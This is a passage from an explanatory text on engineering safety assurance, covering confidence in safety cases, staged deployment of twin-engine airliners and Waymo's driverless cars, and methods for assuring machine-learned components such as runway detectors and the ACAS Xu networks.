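Suppose the claim is that the pump's monitor fails once in 10,000 demands, and the counterclaim is that it fails once in 500. A monitor that fits the claim has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, while one that fits the counterclaim has a 0.25 per cent chance. The score is 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. For 30 tests the chances are 99.7 and 94 per cent, and the score is 0.03. The company could truthfully report in both cases that the monitor had passed every test, but 30 passes give almost no reason to believe the claim over the counterclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgements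 of high, medium or low to exact figures.

A separate team can also write a countercase, which argues that the system is unsafe. The team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, much as an attacker needs only one weakness in a computer's security.

Requiring deductive steps alone would not have saved the Nimrod. Engineers could have validly deduced that the fire risk was under control from the false premise that the bay had equipment that could put out a fire. Requiring them to weigh the evidence might have helped more, because it would have prompted someone to ask what evidence there was for that equipment.

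### How much confidence a case can give

A long safety case can be weak even if every part of it looks strong. When every step is deductive and the lowest claims are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each of the lowest claims. With 20 such claims, each 95 per cent certain, confidence in the top claim is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If each is 99 per cent certain, it is about 82 per cent.

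Even moderate confidence can be valuable when engineers combine it with experience. On his web page at SRI, a research institute, Rushby considers an assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a system has no faults and has then seen it handle m demands without failure. Let x be the chance that a faulty version would also have survived those m demands. The chance that the system survives another 10m is then:

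(0.9 + 0.1x¹¹) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

The lowest possible value is 93 per cent, when x is about 0.78. An assessor who started without that confidence and treated every failure rate as equally likely would put the chance at 1 in 11, or 9 per cent.

The 90 per cent is hard to justify. Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. They altered the examples that the methods' inventors had used and got implausible results from all 12. Bloomfield and Rushby's simple multiplication avoids some of these problems, but it still depends on people's estimates for each claim and on the claims being independent.

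### Evidence that safety cases work

The main study in the dispute between Leveson and Wilkinson is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically. Views on whether the rules improved safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it can't show that safety cases reduced accidents.

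Better evidence on whether safety cases work is hard to get. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), citing Sujan and Habli, gives two reasons: major accidents are too rare for useful statistics, and industries prepare their safety cases in very different ways. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry, but note that most other safety activities have not been shown to be effective either. This is a fair objection to singling out safety cases for criticism, but it gives no reason to prefer them to other methods.

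Research on defeaters is at an even earlier stage. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of publications and often found partial safety cases with no mention of defeaters. Its final collection contained six safety arguments, some of them written by the research team. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers record defeaters inconsistently and often leave out the reasons for raising or dismissing them. They propose a standard card that records who raised a doubt, why, and how the team resolved it. They have applied the card to two example systems but have not yet studied whether it helps users.

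Language models can produce many objections to a safety case, known as defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested them on two case studies, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses 171 AI-generated defeaters for a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. One defeater was that nobody had analysed the inner workings of the car's radar and machine-learning system. Human raters judged that it identified a reasonable flaw in a specific place but gave only a generic reason. Such ratings measure how sensible an objection sounds, not whether pursuing it would uncover a real fault.

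In his reply to Leveson, Rae suggested experiments on reviewers that would be much easier than comparing accident rates. Researchers could test which errors reviewers tend to miss, whether a written argument helps them spot weaknesses, and whether they find fewer problems after someone tells them the system is probably safe. The researchers could plant errors like those in the Nimrod case and count how many each group of reviewers catches.

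## Entering service in stages

Companies write a safety case before anyone depends on the product, but some failure modes appear only in service. The Patriot's clock fault became dangerous when crews left the system running for days, which its designers had not expected. Few complex systems would enter service if engineers first had to understand every failure mode. Regulators often treat early service as a further stage of testing. They let a few copies operate in easy conditions or under close supervision, and allow wider use as the operating record grows.

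*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) argues that airliner certification already works like this. A new type might make 1,000 test flights before approval, while a successful type makes 100 million or more flights in its lifetime. The test flights can't support a prediction that far ahead, but at first certifiers need confidence only in about the next six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record supports confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet. This is a theory of why certification succeeds. Certifiers don't follow it as a procedure, and the formal standard still covers the whole life of the type.

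### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

Regulators allowed twin-engine airliners to make long flights over water in stages. An airliner with two engines can fly on one, but if that one also stops, it has to glide. American rules therefore long kept most twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an airport. In 1985 the FAA began to allow 120 minutes for aircraft whose engines had proved reliable in service, and in 1988 it made 180 minutes possible for those with a better record. Its targets were about 0.05 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for the 120-minute limit and 0.02 for the 180-minute limit.

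A rough calculation shows what the stricter target achieves. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance that one of the two engines stops in a given hour is 4 × 10⁻⁵. The chance that the other stops during a three-hour diversion is 6 × 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is:

4 × 10⁻⁵ × 6 × 10⁻⁵ = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

With the looser target and a two-hour diversion, it is 10⁻⁸.

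Engines suit this approach because they fail often enough for regulators to measure the rate, and a single failure is rarely a disaster. A fleet that runs its engines for a million hours a year would have about 20 shutdowns a year at the stricter target. Regulators could use that rate to calculate the much lower rate of double failures without waiting for one. But the calculation leaves out causes that can stop both engines. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 lost both engines over the Atlantic after a fuel leak, and glided to the Azores.

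Boeing's 777 received 180-minute approval in 1995, before it had carried any paying passengers. Boeing had studied the causes of engine shutdowns on earlier aircraft and made about 1,000 flights that imitated airline service. This testing replaced the usual period of restricted service, but engineers knew what to test for partly because earlier twin-engine aircraft had been crossing oceans for ten years.

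### Where a driverless car may drive

Developers of driverless cars limit early service by restricting the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which they intend a car to drive. A first domain might be one district's streets in dry weather at low speeds. The developer can then add rain, another district or faster roads, one at a time. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, keeps its cars to urban roads that it has mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

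A restricted domain gives engineers fewer situations to test, but it protects people only if the car stays inside it. A car can easily detect when it reaches the edge of its map. Roadworks that have changed a street within the map, or rain that has become too heavy, may be much harder to detect.

Developers also can't always rank domains by difficulty, as envelope expansion requires. Freeways have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but mistakes there happen at much higher speeds. Safe driving in a city centre is therefore only partial evidence that a system will drive safely on freeways.

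### How many miles would be enough?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the chance of covering a given mile without a death, R, was 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. For a confidence level C, the number of miles without a death must be at least:

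n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

This is the zero-failure bound with miles in place of hours. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. The same formula gives much shorter distances for commoner events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Event-free miles for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
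| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |

These are minimum distances, because they assume nothing goes wrong. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would be very unlikely to cover 275 million miles without a death. To estimate a death rate near the human one to within 20 per cent, testers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving before release. They called for other testing methods and for regulations that could adapt as evidence came in.

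### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly by running a taxi service. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 183 crashes instead of 1,024. They were in about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, instead of 58.

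Differences this large aren't due to chance, so the main question is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo counts every crash in which someone reports an injury, whoever was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and adds an estimate of the injury crashes that nobody reports, about 32 per cent of the total. Without that addition, the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. Waymo also adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which is reasonable but depends on a model.

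The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, did a separate study of about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. Carrier Management (2026) gives the results by city:

| City | Injury crashes, by Waymo's analysis | Police-reportable crashes, by IIHS's analysis |
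|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more (small sample) |

The studies found reductions overall, although they measured different outcomes over different periods. San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's analysis and a much smaller one in IIHS's, which suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of outcome and benchmark. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that driverless cars often travel empty. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, so it can have a lower injury rate without being better at avoiding crashes.

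Together these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets they have used. The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles applies only if there are no deaths in that distance, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city driving because it includes rural roads and freeways.

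Neither analysis shows how the cars compare with human drivers on freeways. Waymo leaves freeways out of its benchmarks, and its driverless cars did not drive on them during the period IIHS studied. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways.

The 271 million miles also come from many versions of the software and from five urban areas, with a third of them in Phoenix and only 3 per cent in Atlanta. A good average could hide a failure mode that appears only in the latest version or only in a new place.

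### Conservative Bayesian inference

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers knew before road testing began. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but few assessors could justify a complete prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the one or two beliefs that the evidence supports, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them.

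Suppose a port wants driverless trucks that fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 trips. After simulations and checks of a simple emergency brake, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the true figure is 1 in 10,000 or better, but can't say how bad it might otherwise be. In the least favourable case, the truck either fails on exactly 1 trip in 10,000 or only just misses the requirement, at slightly more than 1 in 1,000. A much worse truck would be less of a worry, because it would probably fail during the test. After n trips without a failure, the confidence that the truck meets the requirement is at least:

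(0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

Confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 830 trips, while the rule of three requires 3,000. An assessor who began with only 10 per cent confidence would need about 5,700 trips.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. If an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the cars are already 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough. At 10 per cent confidence, the figure is 476 million.

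The reduction in testing depends on a very strong prior belief. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars have serious-injury crashes about 19 times less often than human drivers, so 90 per cent confidence in a hundredfold reduction in deaths would be hard to defend. The method at least requires the assessor to state the prior belief openly, so others can challenge it.

### Letting safe operation earn more operation

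In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use conservative Bayesian inference to plan the growth of a vehicle fleet. They ask how much further the fleet can drive before the chance of a mishap exceeds an agreed limit, rather than whether a vehicle is safe enough for its whole life. Each period of safe driving extends that distance, a process they call "confidence bootstrapping".

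In the simplest version, the assessor starts with some confidence that the design has no dangerous faults at all. The table shows how much further driving this allows if the assessor wants to be 95 per cent sure of no mishap:

| Initial confidence that there are no dangerous faults | Further driving, as a multiple of past safe driving |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |
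| 95% | 100 |

Suppose an assessor is 92 per cent sure that a mine's driverless trucks have no dangerous faults. After two months without a mishap, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the next ten will also pass without one, provided the fleet stays the same size. Those ten months bring the total distance driven to six times what it was. If the fleet instead grows at a steady rate from nothing, the total distance rises with the square of time, so reaching six times the past total takes √6, or about 2.45, times as long. One safe year then supports the same confidence for slightly less than a year and a half more.

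Faster growth uses up the allowance sooner. In one example, a manufacturer that has built vehicles at a steady rate for five years can be confident about the next 7.2 years. If it suddenly quadruples production, that period drops to 4.5 years. Increasing production in smaller steps can reduce the drop.

For cars on public roads, nobody could claim much confidence in a complete absence of faults. Bishop and colleagues therefore consider an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that a car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and who wants a 90 per cent chance of getting through each stage without one. For a short trial, this allows about three times as much driving as the cars have already done:

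1. One car drives for a month.
2. Three cars drive for the next month.
3. Nine cars drive for the month after that, which brings the total to 13 car-months.
4. The record now supports another 39 car-months, so the nine cars can continue for 4.3 months.

The stages don't remove the initial 20 per cent doubt about the design. If the design is bad, an accident will eventually happen, but slow growth makes it more likely that only a few cars will be on the road when it does.

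In this method, a single accident removes all confidence in the car's safety. That is sensible at the start, because a car meant to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres should not have one in its first 100,000. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have some accidents. Once there have been many, engineers can measure the accident rate with ordinary statistics. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the period between the first accident and that point.

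They also assume that neither the vehicle nor its use changes. This may be true of trucks in a mine, but developers of driverless cars update their software often. Repairing a machine-learned system after an accident may not make it safer, since its failure rate could rise and fall with successive repairs.

### Carrying evidence across a change

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a developer's cars must drive after a software update or a move to a new city, depending on how sure the assessor is that the change makes the cars no more dangerous. Suppose the cars have already driven 69 million miles without a death, under the assumptions that made this distance sufficient for the original claim. An assessor who is certain about the change needs no further miles. One who is 99 per cent sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80 per cent sure needs about 170 million. The last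 figure is higher than the original requirement because the assessor began with strong confidence in the old version, but has only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) analyses a milder change, from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84 per cent confident that the car fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises that figure to 90 per cent. The winter record adds about as much confidence as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would, and further winter driving would add little.

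The example covers the easier case, moving from harsh conditions to mild ones with the software unchanged. A company moving from city streets to freeways would struggle to justify 90 per cent confidence that freeways were no more dangerous.

### Gaps in the record

Calculations of this kind also depend on what the operator recorded. A car's safety monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider logs that record failures but not their type. The missing detail makes no difference while there are no failures, but after one failure it can make an assessment far too optimistic. In one of their cases, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 1,000 times as much further failure-free operation to regain confidence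 as one who doesn't, and in another case no amount is enough.

Knowing which of the two mistakes a monitor made can leave an assessor more doubtful about it. A good monitor might almost never make one of them, so seeing that mistake is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that something went wrong can't draw this conclusion, so a method that is conservative for the data it uses may not be conservative about what really happened.

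The type of failure can also be hard to establish. If the car brakes and doesn't crash, the log doesn't show whether it would have crashed without braking. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened, and the simulation may be wrong.

Long runs of success can mislead too if conditions persist from one trip to the next. A car might drive safely through months of good weather and then fail repeatedly in a storm. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that if an assessor starts with too little confidence and allows for this possibility, more failure-free driving can eventually lower that confidence. A very long run may mean only that the car has not yet met the conditions in which it fails.

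### The public as a test population

A developer that learns from a driverless car's early service exposes pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers to failure modes that nobody has found yet. Unlike passengers, who choose to ride, these people haven't agreed to take part. Medical researchers normally need consent before they try a new treatment on someone, but a car company can't get consent from everyone on a street.

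The usual reply is that delay also leads to deaths, because human drivers kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting that record. Waymo estimated that at 4 million miles a week, its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. Suspending them for a year at that scale would mean about 45 more such crashes. This assumes that people would otherwise drive the same distance themselves, which isn't true of the miles the cars travel empty.

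Some advocates go further and argue for releasing cars before they are as safe as human drivers, because the experience will help developers improve them. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, built a model to compare small short-term risks with larger long-term gains. Those gains depend on how much developers learn from service, which is uncertain, and on whether they could learn the same things with a trained driver ready to take over.

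The harm done by delay is now a strong argument for Waymo's service on city streets, where the evidence favours the cars and pedestrians benefit too. The argument was much weaker when the service began, because nobody could then know whether delay would cause deaths or prevent them. It is also weaker for freeways. Developers can reasonably ask the public to accept an uncertain risk at the start only if they keep that risk small, and a good record in one domain doesn't justify skipping this limited-risk stage in the next.

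### What staged use requires

Staged use is defensible only if someone will notice when things go wrong. Operators need to record near misses as well as crashes, along with the distance driven, the software version and the conditions. Outsiders need enough of this data to check the operator's claims. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. Its researchers also had to read crash reports by hand, and they want a standard national reporting system. The operator should decide in advance which results will stop the expansion, because people can get used to warning signs, as NASA did with eroded O-rings.

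Operators must also be able to reverse each step. A robotaxi company can withdraw its cars from one city or type of road before it has a fix, while still serving others. Reversal becomes harder as people come to depend on a system. The army, for example, could not simply switch off the Patriot battery at Dhahran. A developer that publishes an AI model's weights can't reverse that step, because it can't recall the copies.

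Finally, the harm from a failure during the trial must be limited. A car crash usually hurts a few people, so a regulator may decide that a small fleet's risk is acceptable. The first serious accident at a reactor could be a catastrophe, so its operator can't use accidents to find out whether the design is safe. Even with cars, the harm stays limited only if they fail separately. If thousands receive the same faulty update, they may all fail in the same way at once, so operators need to release both vehicles and software updates in stages.

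## Assuring systems with machine-learned components

Suppose an airliner has a camera and a program that finds the runway in each image. To build the program, engineers collected thousands of images in which people had marked a runway, and a training program adjusted the weights (the numbers inside a neural network) until the network's answers matched the marks. Nobody wrote rules for recognising a runway. Developers train other networks to detect pedestrians or to keep drones clear of other aircraft. Each network has a defined job, so engineers can at least say what would count as a failure, which is much harder for a general-purpose model.

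### Where the traditional process breaks

The first five of the eight traditional steps still work. Engineers can describe the airports, weather and lighting the aircraft will land in, and require the system to locate the runway. They can identify hazards, such as mistaking a taxiway for a runway, limit how often each may occur, and check that these limits make the aircraft safe enough.

The first difficulty is in step 6, the specification. Nobody can write down which patterns of pixels make up a runway, so the labelled images become part of the specification, and a gap in them has the same effect as a missing requirement. If no image shows a runway under snow, the engineers have never specified what the network should do there, and a reviewer has no blank entry in a document to reveal the omission. An incorrect label has the same effect as an incorrect requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby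 point out that training sets are so large that developers often use another AI system to label them, which makes the quality of the labels doubtful.

Step 7, verification, is affected more. Reviewers can't find the reasons behind the design by reading it, because it consists of thousands or even billions of weights. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts this with ordinary source code, which engineers can trace to the requirements. Code coverage is also almost useless, because a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single image can exercise every statement in the program. Testers also can't assume that similar images get similar answers. Researchers have completely changed a network's answer by altering images too slightly for a person to notice.

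That leaves statistical testing. If the network finds the runway in every one of 30,000 independent test images, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than 1 in 10,000. At ten images a second, this still allows a miss every 17 minutes on average. One missed image does little harm if the system finds the runway in the next, but misses tend to come several in a row, because glare that hides the runway in one image is usually still there a tenth of a second later. The safety case at step 8 therefore has weak support for its central claim, that the network will work on images outside the test set.

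### Learning assurance

*Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems*, a special condition from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, treats existing certification specifications as inadequate for machine-learned components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has proposed "learning assurance" to fill this gap. Its March 2024 concept paper defines this as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and have enough generalisation and robustness. Generalisation means performing adequately on new data in service, and robustness means continuing to do so in all foreseeable conditions, including when the input changes slightly.

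Engineers often draw the traditional process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and tests coming up the right. EASA's version is a W, because it adds data and training in the middle. For the runway detector, it might go like this:

1. Requirements: engineers set the acceptable miss rate and define the component's operational design domain, including distances, approach angles, light and weather.
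2. Data: they collect images from the whole domain, check the marks, and keep some images back for testing.
3. Training: they choose the type of network, train it and record how they did so.
4. Checking the trained network: they test it on the images they kept back, look for conditions in which it does badly, and add blur or noise to see whether its answers change.
5. Implementation: they adapt the network to the aircraft's computer and repeat the tests, because compressing or rounding the weights can change its answers.
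6. Final verification: they check again that the data covered the domain, then test the complete system against its requirements.

Covering the domain with tests is the hardest part. Suppose engineers divide distance, approach angle, position of the sun, visibility and runway surface into ten ranges each. That makes 100,000 combinations, so a million test images would average only ten per combination. Even if the network found the runway in all ten, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate in that combination would be 26 per cent. To claim a lower miss rate, engineers have to assume that success in one combination carries over to its neighbours, and they still won't have tested a condition that nobody thought to list. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA's framework for giving developers limited guidance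 on defining the domain.

A machine-learned component can meet its performance threshold and still be unsafe. A detector that missed every snow-covered runway could find 99.9 per cent of runways if snow appeared in only one test image in a thousand. SAE International and EUROCAE's description of safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance" at agreed thresholds is therefore too simple. Their planned standard guards against such failures partly by requiring a separate hazard assessment, but that would help here only if the assessors considered snow.

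### The rules in late 2026

Both bodies limit what a learned component may do. According to its concept paper, EASA will at first accept networks trained on labelled examples only at Level C or below, where the worst effect of a failure is "major", and networks that find patterns in unlabelled data only at Level D or below. The planned SAE/EUROCAE standard also stops at Level C, and covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service. A detector that steered an aircraft as it landed in fog would probably fall outside both limits, because a wrong answer could be catastrophic. One that helped a pilot with a clear view might qualify, although the pilot could come to rely on it too much. EASA (2026) warns regulators that simply putting a person "in the loop" is not enough.

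Neither set of rules was final at the start of December 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They set general standards, which a second proposal will apply to particular areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency had not yet responded to them. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds networks that learn by trial and error and systems that work with little or no human supervision.

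The joint standard (SAE ARP6983 and EUROCAE ED-324) is behind schedule. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and supporting information due six months later.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

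Formal proof can go further than testing, at least for small networks. The best-known example concerns an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored the results in a large table. They then trained 45 networks to imitate the table in about a thousandth of the space. The networks take seven inputs, including the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft, and output one of five answers: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary.

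*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to prove properties of these networks. Each network has 300 nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive ("on"), or zero if it isn't ("off"). If engineers knew which nodes were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off.

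A toy network shows how a solver can avoid trying them all. Its input is the distance d to the other aircraft in kilometres, and its two nodes are a = max(0, 5 − d) and b = max(0, 2 − d). The warning score is a + 2b. To prove that the score is above 3 whenever d is less than 2, the solver searches for an exception. Below 2 km both nodes must be on, so:

score = (5 − d) + 2(2 − d) = 9 − 3d

A score of 3 or less would require d to be at least 2, so there is no exception. Reluplex does this on a larger scale. It starts with trial values that may break the rules for some nodes, repairs them one at a time, and splits the problem into "on" and "off" cases only when necessary.

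Katz and colleagues proved that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never when it is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not change the advice.

But these proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. An aircraft gets new advice every second as it turns and moves, and the proofs don't show that the whole sequence avoids a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined whole sequences under generous assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the protected aircraft obeyed instantly, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. They started from near-collisions, with the aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards second by second to find what could have led to them. To keep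 the number of cases finite, they rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks.

Bak and Tran usually found a near-collision within a minute. When they replayed these cases on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still came too close. In one case, a slower aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the system turned it back. Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the version with rounding, and only within narrow limits. One proof fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 200 and 185 feet per second. Another covered speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second for the protected aircraft, and took 32 minutes to check 3.7 million cases. At 964 feet per second, they found another near-collision with the original networks.

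Random simulation was much less effective at finding near-collisions. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million would have contained no near-collisions.

The analysis exposed faults in a prototype, which is a good argument for using formal methods. However, collision avoidance suits these methods unusually well, because the networks have few inputs and engineers can define a collision in feet. A runway detector receives perhaps a million pixels, and nobody can state mathematically when those pixels show a runway. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, accept that formal methods can verify networks with few inputs, but not the large networks that interpret camera images.

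### The dependability and trustworthiness perspectives

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two perspectives on assuring learned components. From the dependability perspective, engineers treat the component as unreliable and surround it with simpler systems they can assure by traditional means. From the trustworthiness perspective, they try to justify confidence in the component itself through careful training, testing and analysis. Learning assurance mainly follows the trustworthiness perspective, although EASA also calls for measures against the risk that remains when developers can't fully explain a network. Many projects combine the two perspectives, and differ in how much of the safety case depends on the learned component.

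In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) favour the dependability perspective and urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of "safe AI". Their approach works well when a guard can check the result without using machine learning. If a drone must stay inside a block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect that it is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can take over. Designers can sometimes change the job to make such a guard possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

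Engineers can also check a learned model's outputs against trusted physics. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe their company's system for engineering simulations and space operations, in which learned models propose actions and the system uses fixed rules and validated physical calculations to decide whether to accept them. It doesn't use a model's confidence in its own answer as the check, because the model can be confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions.

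### When the guard has to see the road

A driverless car is much harder to guard. Its perception system detects what is around the car, and another component plans a route through those surroundings. Engineers can write a conventional program that rejects any plan leading to a collision, but that program relies on the perception system to locate obstacles. If the perception system has missed a pedestrian, the program will accept a plan to drive through the spot where the pedestrian is.

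In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next few seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle, as unknown and as a bicycle again, and it never correctly predicted her path. A safety monitor that relied on the same perception output would have had the same errors. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

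Emergency braking is the obvious simple guard, because a radar can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers could assure it for a narrow purpose, such as preventing forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But it can brake hard unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. Existing systems also did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions in tests by the American Automobile Association.

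A guard with its own learned perception could cover more, but as with separately written programs, nobody can show that it would fail independently of the main system. Some situations are also hard for any system. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under the wheels of a robotaxi, which then dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included this situation.

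One suggested design has three layers. Suppose a self-driving car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A second, more cautious learned system treats every unidentified object as a possible danger and changes lanes early. If this middle layer fails to change lanes, the emergency brake stops the car. The safety case then needs to claim only that the middle layer keeps emergency stops rare, which is much easier to support than a claim that it never misses a pedestrian.

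This design is sensible, but the emergency brake can guarantee safety only against the dangers it detects, and the car still depends on learned perception for the rest. A reactor's shutdown system is in a better position because it can measure temperature and pressure directly, and the reactor has a safe state to move to.

Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective can therefore reply that someone has to assess the learned part anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby partly concede this, accepting that a guard may need AI to perceive its surroundings. They also suggest that trustworthiness methods may be adequate for a simple learned component that recognises whether a car is on a highway or in city traffic and selects the right emergency guard.

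The case for relying on testing alone is strongest when the reliability target is modest. A major failure condition is allowed to occur up to 10⁻⁵ times per flight hour. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that limit with 95 per cent confidence, and a hundred copies running day and night would accumulate those hours in about four months. Engineers would not need to understand the network's reasoning, provided that the tests matched real use, the test oracle caught every failure and nobody retrained the network afterwards.

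The same calculation gives 3 billion hours for a catastrophic condition. Waymo's record shows that cars with learned perception can have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that evidence came from years of service, and no analysis of the networks could have supplied it beforehand. Proof that a large network is robust would not be enough either, because a robust network can still give the same wrong answer to every slight variation of an image. EASA's initial ceiling of Level C is therefore reasonable for a learned component that no simpler system can check.

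## Finding the failure modes of general-purpose AI models

Unlike a runway detector, a general-purpose AI model has no single job from which engineers could predict its failures. People use it to write code, answer medical questions, run office software and much else. Failure mode and effects analysis doesn't help much either, because it requires parts with known functions, and nobody can say what each of a model's billions of weights is for.

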